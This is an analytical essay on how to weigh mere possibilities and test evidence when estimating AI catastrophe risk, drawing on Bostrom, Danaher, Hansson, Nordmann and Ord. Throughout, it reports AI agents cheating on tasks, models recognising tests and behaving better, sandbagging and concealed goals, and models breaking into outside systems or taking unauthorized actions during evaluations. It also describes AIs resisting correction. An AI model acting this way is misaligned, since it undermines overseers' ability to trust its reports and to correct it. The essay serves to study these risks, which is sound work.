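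In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which offers something closer to Graunt's figure. It is a public record of the company's own safety tests, including how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

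One case of cheating would have been enough to show that agents can cheat. The rates also show that, in these tests, it isn't a freak event even for the model that cheated least. If each run is independent and has a 0.8% chance of cheating, there is about a 55% chance of at least one case in 100 runs. And the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The number of possible goals can't explain this gap, because it is the same for every company. The explanation has to involve how the companies made their models, or how the models reacted to the tests. (A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.)

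These rates don't measure the probability of catastrophe, because cheating on a task is not an attempt to take power, and an agent that did attempt it would also have to succeed before anybody stopped it. The rates come from particular models in 25 scenarios, so they may not hold for ordinary use, let alone for more powerful models that don't exist yet. Nobody can count catastrophes the way Graunt counted thousands of deaths, because there are no records of what happened to other civilizations that built superintelligence.

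A measured rate can still affect an estimate of catastrophe by changing the probability of one of its premises. Carlsmith gave a probability of 40% to the premise that safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Suppose someone with the same credence thinks results like Gray Swan's are twice as likely if this premise is true as if it is false, perhaps because two of the models cheated in more than half of their runs. Their credence in the premise should rise to about 57%, and Carlsmith's overall estimate to about 7%. Someone else may give more weight to the fact that one company got cheating below 1%, and think the results half as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Their credence should fall to 25%, and the overall estimate to about 3%. Researchers can't tell from cheating rates alone which of them is right. They would also need to know whether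 models that cheat more in tests cause more serious trouble in use, and whether the connection holds as models become more capable.

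## Can a possibility that nobody can rule out cancel evidence of safety?

A possibility that nobody can rule out can weaken evidence of safety, but it cancels the evidence only if the possibility is nearly certain. It leaves a person's starting credence in harm unchanged and limits how far that evidence can lower it. A possibility demonstration, by contrast, can raise the starting credence by refuting a guarantee of safety.

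The best-known possibility of this kind is the "treacherous turn" described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a scheming AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its harmful goals only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom uses the idea to argue against the proposal to watch a new AI in a controlled environment and release it if it behaves well. If a harmful AI would also behave well there, good behavior doesn't show whether the AI is harmful.

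### What a passed test is worth

Suppose you have a credence of 10% that a system is harmful, and safe systems always pass a certain test. Let *q* be the probability that a harmful system passes. Bayes' theorem gives your credence after a pass:

P(harmful | pass) = 0.1 × q / (0.1 × q + 0.9)

If harmful systems pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers your credence that the system is harmful from 10% to about 0.6%. If they always pass, your credence stays at 10%. If you think these two cases are equally likely, *q* is the average of 0.05 and 1, or 0.525, and a pass lowers your credence to about 5.5%.

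More generally, let *c* be your credence that a harmful system would conceal its goals and be certain to pass. A harmful system that doesn't conceal its goals has a 5% chance of passing each test, independent of the other tests.

| Credence in concealment (c) | Credence in harm after one pass | After many passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.3% |
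| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Someone who objects that the AI "could be faking" has shown only that *c* is above 0. If *c* is 0.01, the objection hardly matters. To show that the test is nearly worthless, they have to argue that a harmful system would probably fake.

The last column shows why repeating a test soon stops helping. With *c* at 0.5, a second pass lowers the credence only from 5.5% to 5.3%, and a hundred more passes barely change it, because nearly all the remaining probability of harm comes from systems that would pass every time. To get below 5.3%, we would need a test that systems concealing harmful behavior sometimes fail, or evidence that concealment is unlikely.

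No credence in the table is above the initial 10%, so the possibility of faking doesn't make good behavior evidence of harm. A pass would be evidence of harm only if harmful systems passed more often than safe ones. If safe systems failed one test in ten through honest mistakes, while harmful ones concealed their goals and always passed, a pass would raise the credence in harm from 10% to 11%.

### The comparison with skeptical theism

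John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares the treacherous turn to an argument that skeptical theists make in defense of God. Their opponents start from suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer burning in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They infer that it probably is pointless, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Skeptical theists reject this inference on the grounds that humans know so little about what is possible and valuable that unseen reasons may justify any apparent evil.

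Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI, thinks Bostrom similarly blocks the inference that an AI is safe because it seems safe. In both cases the defense depends on a mind whose plans may extend far beyond what people can follow. Danaher suspects that no amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom. Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. One of his examples is an AI that lets people shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with a similar goal.

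Critics of skeptical theism argue that its doubts extend to moral decisions. If you find a bleeding child tied to a tree, you should obviously help. But someone who thinks that unseen reasons may justify any suffering has no grounds to be confident that helping is right. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn similarly undermines people's beliefs, though only about AI, and that this leads to a dilemma.

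One option is to keep testing carefully and to drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, because it would stop tests from counting as evidence of safety. Bostrom also imagines an AI that fails hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. If people must take that seriously, Danaher writes, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson may already be hiding its abilities. He compares this to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but people rightly ignore his point when they make plans.

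The other option is to accept the idea and be far more alarmed than Bostrom. His scenarios may sound outlandish only because people judge them by what humans could do. In that case, Danaher thinks, people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against them. Pointing to AI's benefits wouldn't help, because nobody could tell whether a benefit today was part of a harmful plan.

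Danaher doesn't choose between these options. He asks participants in the debate to settle its "modal standard", the standard for claims about what is possible or probable for a superintelligence.

The test calculation suggests that a possibility should weaken evidence only to the extent that it is probable. By that standard, neither option follows. Suspecting Watson would be absurd because *c* is tiny for a quiz program that gives no sign of being able to form long-term plans or deceive its makers. Shutting down all research because no test can count for anything assumes that *c* is 1 for every system.

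The comparison with Hume also seems unfair to Bostrom. We know why an agent might behave well only until it no longer needs to, as fraudsters and spies do, but nobody has a plausible explanation of why the sun would rise reliably until tomorrow and then stop. The explanation for agents applies only to systems that can plan and can tell when people are watching, so it gives no reason to distrust machines in general.

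An AI that hides its abilities remains a difficulty, because people estimate *c* partly from how capable a system seems. But hiding abilities is itself an ability that a system has to acquire. Bostrom allows that there may be a moment when an AI has thought of deceiving people but hasn't yet hidden the thought, though he expects it to be brief. Whether developers would notice it depends on how gradually the skill develops and how closely they are looking, so we can't determine this by reflection alone.

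### What people can examine

Danaher mentions one way in which an AI is harder to judge than God. Testers see an AI only in the situations they set up, whereas believers think God made nearly everything, so nearly everything is some evidence of what God intends.

But people can examine an AI in ways that they can't examine a god. They can run the same model thousands of times with small changes to the situation, compare it with weaker predecessors, and inspect its internal activity. They can also train some models to conceal a harmful goal and see whether testers catch them. If the testers catch 40 out of 50, concealers pass 20% of the time instead of always. With *c* at 0.5, a pass then lowers the credence in harm to about 1.4% instead of 5.5%. This estimate may be too low, because concealers trained on purpose may be easier to catch than one that training produces by accident.

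Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July of that year, presents such evidence. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment. It concludes from this and other evidence, including the record of earlier models, that such misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

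Developers can also search an AI's past behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records of model activity, which found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during tests. A fourth case turned up in relevant records that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Theologians have no evidence like this, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was, as the missed case shows.

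Sometimes even the people who ran the tests disagree about *q*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were in a test. Better training would be a reason to lower one's credence in harm, whereas awareness would mean that harmful models had become more likely to pass. The improved scores fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires finding out how the models behave when nothing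 suggests a test.

### When silence is weak evidence

Evidence about AI risk can be uninformative even when no AI is hiding anything. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well for or against the risk.

The most convincing argument that AI poses an extinction risk would be a detailed, workable route to extinction, but publishing one would make extinction more likely. Responsible people therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss them for it. Nielsen recalls an investor who complained that pessimists never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. He thinks the lack of a concrete scenario would be a reasonable argument against the danger from asteroid strikes or natural pandemics. The argument is much weaker for AI. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that such a route exists,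 and a 90% chance that nobody would have published it if it did. The fact that nobody has published one then lowers your estimate only to about 9%.

A second paradox is that a convincing argument for a risk tends to make people prevent it. If somebody in the early 1940s had shown that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. A warning that works can therefore look like a false alarm afterward. This weakens the argument that AI will be fine because earlier predictions of disaster did not come true, at least where people acted on those predictions.

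The third is that any route to extinction people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A writer can either tell a concrete story that a human villain could carry out or leave a gap where the machine does something cleverer than the writer can think of, and critics can fairly object to both. But critics face the same obstacle, since they can't list everything a superintelligence might try and show that each attempt would fail. Some limits are still predictable, and Nielsen, for example, is confident that no superintelligence could break the laws of physics.

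He points out that these obstacles would exist even if the worry were "total baloney", so they aren't evidence that the risk is real. They explain why one kind of evidence is missing, but they do little to excuse the lack of evidence about what training does to an AI's goals. Researchers can measure how often models deceive their testers without showing anyone how to cause extinction.

### Low risk without proof of good goals

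In March 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. The model might have behaved better during the tests because it recognized them, and METR noted some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

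Those weeks are good evidence that the model isn't reckless or clumsy. They are weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a chance to do harm, because a patient model would have behaved the same way. But METR was judging the risk from this particular model, and a model that can't yet do great harm is fairly safe whatever its goals are.

That distinction became central in October, when METR reviewed Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the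 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

It is consistent to call the risk low and also say that nobody has ruled out misalignment, because a catastrophe requires both a harmful goal and the ability to act on it:

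P(catastrophe) = P(harmful) × P(succeeds | harmful)

Suppose a model passes a test, and we still think there is a 5.5% chance that it is harmful. If a harmful model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800. If a later model passes the same test but would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if harmful, the risk is 2.75%, fifty times as high. A more capable model may also be better at concealment. Raising *c*, the probability of concealment, from 0.5 to 0.9 brings the risk to about 4.6%, although the test result is the same.

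So reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities has to be re-established for each stronger model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

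Better evidence about goals would help the reassurance last, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training improved its goals or only taught it to do well on such tests. In the example with a 10% starting credence, two careful people who disagree about this could see the same model pass and end up with credences as far apart as 0.6% and 10%. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

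## Can a mere possibility justify precaution?

A mere possibility can justify a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice, as long as no equally plausible possibility counts against taking it. Precautions that require larger sacrifices need more support, because people have to weigh the sacrifice against the risk, and to do that they need at least a rough probability of the harm.

Deciding what to do is different from deciding what to believe. Someone who thinks a fire in their house is very unlikely can sensibly buy fire insurance. But they would be mistaken to think a fire is more likely because losing the house would be terrible.

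### How small a chance is enough?

Suppose a government could delay a powerful AI for a year of safety work. The delay has a cost C, equivalent to a million lives, because medical advances arrive later. A catastrophe would kill L people, here 8 billion. It has a probability *p* without the delay, and the delay would remove a share *r* of that probability. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

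p × r × L > C

If the delay halves the risk, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 in 4,000. At a *p* of 1%, it saves 40 million lives on average, even though there is a 99% chance that nothing would have happened without it. At a *p* of one in a million, it saves 4,000 lives on average and loses a million.

Both values of *p* fit the statement that a catastrophe is possible, so someone who knows only that can't tell whether to delay. They need a reason to think that *p* is above or below 1 in 4,000, but not an exact probability. They also need some idea of *r*, since a delay that developers waste removes no risk. The threshold for *p* is lower for precautions that sacrifice less. If the loss is equivalent to a thousand lives instead of a million, a *p* of 1 in 4 million is enough.

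### Arguments from "can"

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines what people can do when they have no meaningful probabilities. He calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action A has some consequence B. The negative version is that nobody should do A, because it can lead to B and B should not happen. The positive version is that people should do A because it can lead to something good.

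A mere possibility can sometimes justify precaution. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him to stop because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously stop. Pulling the trigger gains him nothing worth having, so even a tiny chance of death is enough reason not to do it.

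The same kind of argument is much weaker against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ. The devices could prove toxic after years of use, but they could also cure people whom current treatments can't. People can invent endless arguments like this, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war. Hansson therefore warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have raised, or only those that suit one's own view. People could easily make both mistakes with the paperclip maximizer because it is so famous.

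Hansson later arranged his checks into five steps:

1. Look for possibilities that point in different directions.
2. Examine them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply two symmetry tests, which ask whether the action could equally well have the opposite effect, and whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by how new they are, whether they have limits in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
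5. Imagine looking back on the decision from different futures, and choose an action that people could defend.

### The paperclip case in five steps

As a mere possibility argument, the paperclip case is that building a superintelligence can lead to a universe of paperclips, so nobody should build one. A possibility that favors building one is easy to find. A superintelligence could prevent a disaster, for instance by designing a vaccine within days of the start of a pandemic. In the 2003 essay that introduced the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom gave a similar reason for building superintelligence soon.

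Hansson illustrates the scientific step with "polywater" in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*. In 1969, some people feared that this supposed form of water would turn all normal water on earth into more of itself and end all life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. Hansson also discusses the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause autism. Researchers found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Researchers can't completely rule out a link, but they also can't rule out one between autism and, for example, strawberry ice cream.

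The literal paperclip story is a weak argument for precaution, since no developer would want that goal. A stronger version is that training gives an AI a goal its developers didn't intend, and the AI resists correction because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. The AI that learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin shows how training can produce an unintended goal. Like the vaccine possibility and unlike polywater, this possibility has a plausible mechanism, but researchers have no group of superintelligences in which to measure how often it happens.

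The paperclip argument has most trouble with the test of alternative effects. It fails this test if the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as important and no less plausible, and Hansson counts two effects as equally plausible when nobody can rank them. If all we know is that a superintelligence could destroy humanity and could save it from destruction, we have no argument against building one. (We have no argument for building one either.)

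Evidence about likelihood can break the tie. Experts put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, so an AI that only protected us from asteroids would have to be extraordinarily safe to be worth the risk. The risks of pandemics and nuclear war are much harder to compare with those of AI. Another way to break the tie is to argue against a narrower action, such as releasing a superintelligence before anyone can check its goals. A temporary precaution is easier to defend than a permanent ban, because waiting a few years might keep most of the benefits, whereas extinction is permanent.

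The test of alternative causes is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible if people don't take the action. A rogue superintelligence can't exist unless somebody builds one, so the argument passes this test for humanity as a whole. It may not pass for a single company, which can answer that a rival would build the same machine anyway. That answer is itself a claim about likelihood and needs evidence.

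The same test also weakens the hopeful argument. Hansson discusses the claim that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination. Biotechnology or something else could too, so without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the claim supports research in general rather than nanotechnology. Likewise, the hope of stopping a pandemic is partly a reason to fund ordinary vaccine research.

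The paperclip maximizer would score near the maximum for seriousness because it would be new, spread through space, last indefinitely, and disrupt every ecosystem and economy on earth. Polywater would have scored almost as high, and so would a superintelligence that protected humanity forever. An author can make an imagined outcome as serious as they like, so a high score can't replace the evidence that the earlier steps require.

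The last step is to imagine looking back on the decision and judging it by what people knew when they made it. Suppose a company skips cheap tests and its AI then causes a disaster that researchers had warned about. That choice would be very hard to defend. If the company runs the tests and the AI turns out to be harmless, the small cost is easy to defend. But if governments ban advanced AI forever because of a thought experiment, and millions of people then die in a pandemic that AI could have stopped, the ban would be hard to defend too. So this step favors precautions that are cheap or reversible, but judging a long delay still requires asking how likely each future was.

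Precautions can be hard to reverse. In the early 1980s, many countries responded to HIV by banning men who have sex with men from ever giving blood. Hansson reported in 2020 that many countries still had the lifetime ban, although newer blood tests meant that it no longer gave any additional protection. By contrast, biologists soon ended their voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They began the pause in July 1974, agreed at a conference the next February that the dangers were manageable, and resumed the work with safeguards. A government that delays AI should therefore announce in advance what evidence would end the delay.

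### When "if" turns into "then"

Hansson's procedure takes time and attention, which some critics think people shouldn't spend on far-fetched possibilities. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes a pattern in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, where a sentence starts with an "if" about a technology that may never exist and ends with a "then" about what needs attention now. For example, it is fair to say that if people could ever conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality is like murder. But this can be shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder, which leaves out the uncertainty in the "if".

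The argument "If a superintelligence wanted only paperclips, it would kill us, so we must stop AI research" has the same fault. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips may be very unlikely, and the conclusion doesn't account for this.

Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource. Worrying about machines that read minds, for instance, draws attention away from implants that already stimulate patients' brains and can affect their moods. He contrasts such worries with global warming, where people first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for specific ways to slow it.

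Nordmann also criticizes a 2006 passage in which Bostrom wrote that assuming human-level AI to be impossible or thousands of years away seemed at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider that it might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probabilities from a lack of certainty. This seems a little harsh, because Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, which makes sense even if its probability is well below 50%. AI has advanced so much since then that his advice now looks good, but that doesn't make uncertainty alone a good argument for it.

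The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation in 2008. In King, Whitaker and Jones's reconstruction of her argument in *Speculative Ethics*, some speculative possibilities would be very good or very bad, and people have to evaluate them to know which to pursue and which to avoid. If ethicists waited until a technology was about to arrive, science would develop without moral guidance. Roache also denied that ethicists should ignore possibilities just because they are very unlikely. Her examples were rescuers who search for a child trapped in a cave even when they will probably not find the child alive, and a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it destroyed the earth.

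King and colleagues answer that there are infinitely many speculative possibilities, so ethicists need a way to choose between them, and likelihood is one obvious criterion. The lawsuit shows that the people who brought it took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone else should have. The cave is a better example, but a successful rescue there is more than a bare possibility. The rescuers know that a child is in the cave and know how rescues sometimes succeed, so they have grounds for thinking that the small chance is real.

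Speculation can also do harm. In 1986, Eric Drexler described tiny self-replicating machines that might turn the world into "grey goo". He later accepted that manufacturing at that scale doesn't require self-replicating machines, but the fear persisted. King and colleagues think this fear probably took attention that ethicists could have given to more substantial problems, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic.

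Roache is right that the stakes matter, but so does likelihood, as her critics say. The inequality above includes both, and it also applies to deciding whether to investigate a danger. Paying a few researchers to do that costs far less than delaying a technology, so a much lower probability of harm can justify it.

Nordmann's standard may now favor studying superintelligence. He suggests judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by whether currently funded research is based on it. Superintelligence hardly met that standard in 2007, but AI companies now spend enormous sums pursuing it. He would presumably still want people to study what those companies are doing rather than the paperclip universe.

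Maslen (2015) argues in *Speculating about technology in ethics* that idealized examples can produce theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations. By imagining a perfectly safe pill against tiredness, we can learn something about a surgeon's duties, but not what a hospital should do about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and works differently in different people. Similarly, we can learn from the paperclip maximizer that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not how long a company should delay its next model.

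### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

Expected-value calculations can go badly wrong when the stakes are enormous. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10^15 chance that the stranger is telling the truth, and he threatens 10^18 people. The expected death toll from refusing is then 1,000, so it seems you should pay. If you lower your estimate of the chance, he can threaten more people.

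Hardly anybody thinks you should pay the stranger, but philosophers disagree about why. Perhaps your credence in the threat should fall faster than the number of victims rises. Or perhaps there is a limit to how much any outcome can count, so that bigger threats eventually make no difference. Hansson's test of alternative effects suggests another reason, that the stranger might just as well kill all those people because you *did* pay. This is less convincing if the stranger's words are even slight evidence that refusing is more dangerous.

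Critics complain that the case for AI risk becomes a Pascal's mugging if each of its steps is only possible. An AI might become superintelligent, it might have a harmful goal, it might escape control, and so on. A chain of five steps could have almost any probability. The whole chain has about a 3% chance if each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, but a 1 in 10 billion chance if each step has a 1% chance.

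At a probability of 3%, the danger to the 8 billion people alive today justifies a great deal of precaution. At 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss among them is less than one life, so an expensive precaution could be worthwhile only if we also counted a vast number of future people. In that case, the comparison with the mugger is fair. We can therefore check an argument for precaution by leaving out future generations and seeing whether it still works. An argument that fails this check may still be right, since future people may matter just as much, but it depends heavily on a very small probability.

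Defenders usually answer that the probabilities aren't tiny, and an estimate such as Carlsmith's 5% certainly isn't. If they are right, the comparison fails. But they need reasons to think each step is likely, and neither the size of the loss nor the fact that nobody has ruled a step out is such a reason.

Some of the reasons given for worrying about AI bear on how likely the harm is. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument step by step before criticizing it. Her first step is that any given superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed AI would probably be economically valuable and because training may produce it even if nobody intends to. Both reasons concern what developers and their methods are likely to do, so evidence can strengthen or weaken them. Bales and colleagues review reasons for the later steps, such as the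 claim that AIs might seek power and obtain it. A critic who finds one of these reasons weak should lower the probability of that step, but not to zero, because a lack of proof doesn't make the probability negligible.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are more skeptical about the numbers. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of dates and probabilities were very common. They argue that such figures make speculation look objective, and cite Nordmann's "if and then" in support. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed what an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and data centers.

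This is a good objection to any probability whose author can't explain where it came from. But leaving out the number doesn't avoid the judgment. A government that rejects the one-year delay because of its cost is acting as if *p* × *r* × L were below C. Bareis and colleagues' advice to study the conditions that a disaster would require is useful to both sides, because the results could raise or lower the estimated likelihood of a step in the chain.

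### What if the reassuring argument is wrong?

A very low estimate of risk deserves suspicion even when the argument for it looks excellent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is really the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

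P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't pessimistic, because a statistical model of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

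Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole earth into more strange matter. One influential analysis, which had about 30 steps, put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk.

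The collider had been running for five years on the basis of an argument that turned out to have a gap. The argument relied on the fact that natural collisions hadn't destroyed the earth or the stars we can see. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare survival was. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up.

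Ord and colleagues ask how reliable the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider would have to be. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of about 6.5 billion people, the population at the time, then the chance of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument times the chance of such a flaw, P(X | not A) × P(not A), has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They call these numbers illustrative, but think that anyone who relies on a figure that low should argue for it. One could reply that a flawed safety argument doesn't make a collider dangerous, and that most of the feared disasters would need very strange physics. That may well be right, but it is the kind of further argument they are asking for.

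They do not recommend forbidding everything that can't be proved safe. Dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel, which is Hansson's test of alternative effects again. An unintended goal in a powerful AI does have a plausible mechanism for causing harm, so a flawed safety argument could leave a substantial risk. If a company claimed its new model had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, we should doubt the number, because arguments about AI are surely less reliable than arguments in particle physics.

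The same formula applies to alarming arguments. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that makes disaster 99% likely if it is sound. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The probability of disaster is then

0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.72

These odds are still terrible, but the chance of survival has risen from 1% to about 28%. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for mistakes raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones. It can move an estimate such as 5% either way, depending on how likely disaster would be if the argument for 5% failed.

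Independent arguments for safety can reduce the risk that one mistake undermines the whole case. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes first argued that they would decay almost at once, then considered what would happen if they didn't. Either they would grow so slowly that the earth would reach the end of its natural life first, or similar black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The argument from the stars would hold even if the theory of decay were wrong. An AI company could similarly argue that its model lacks harmful goals and, separately, that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it had them. The second argument would protect people from a mistake in the first only if it didn't rely on the same tests.
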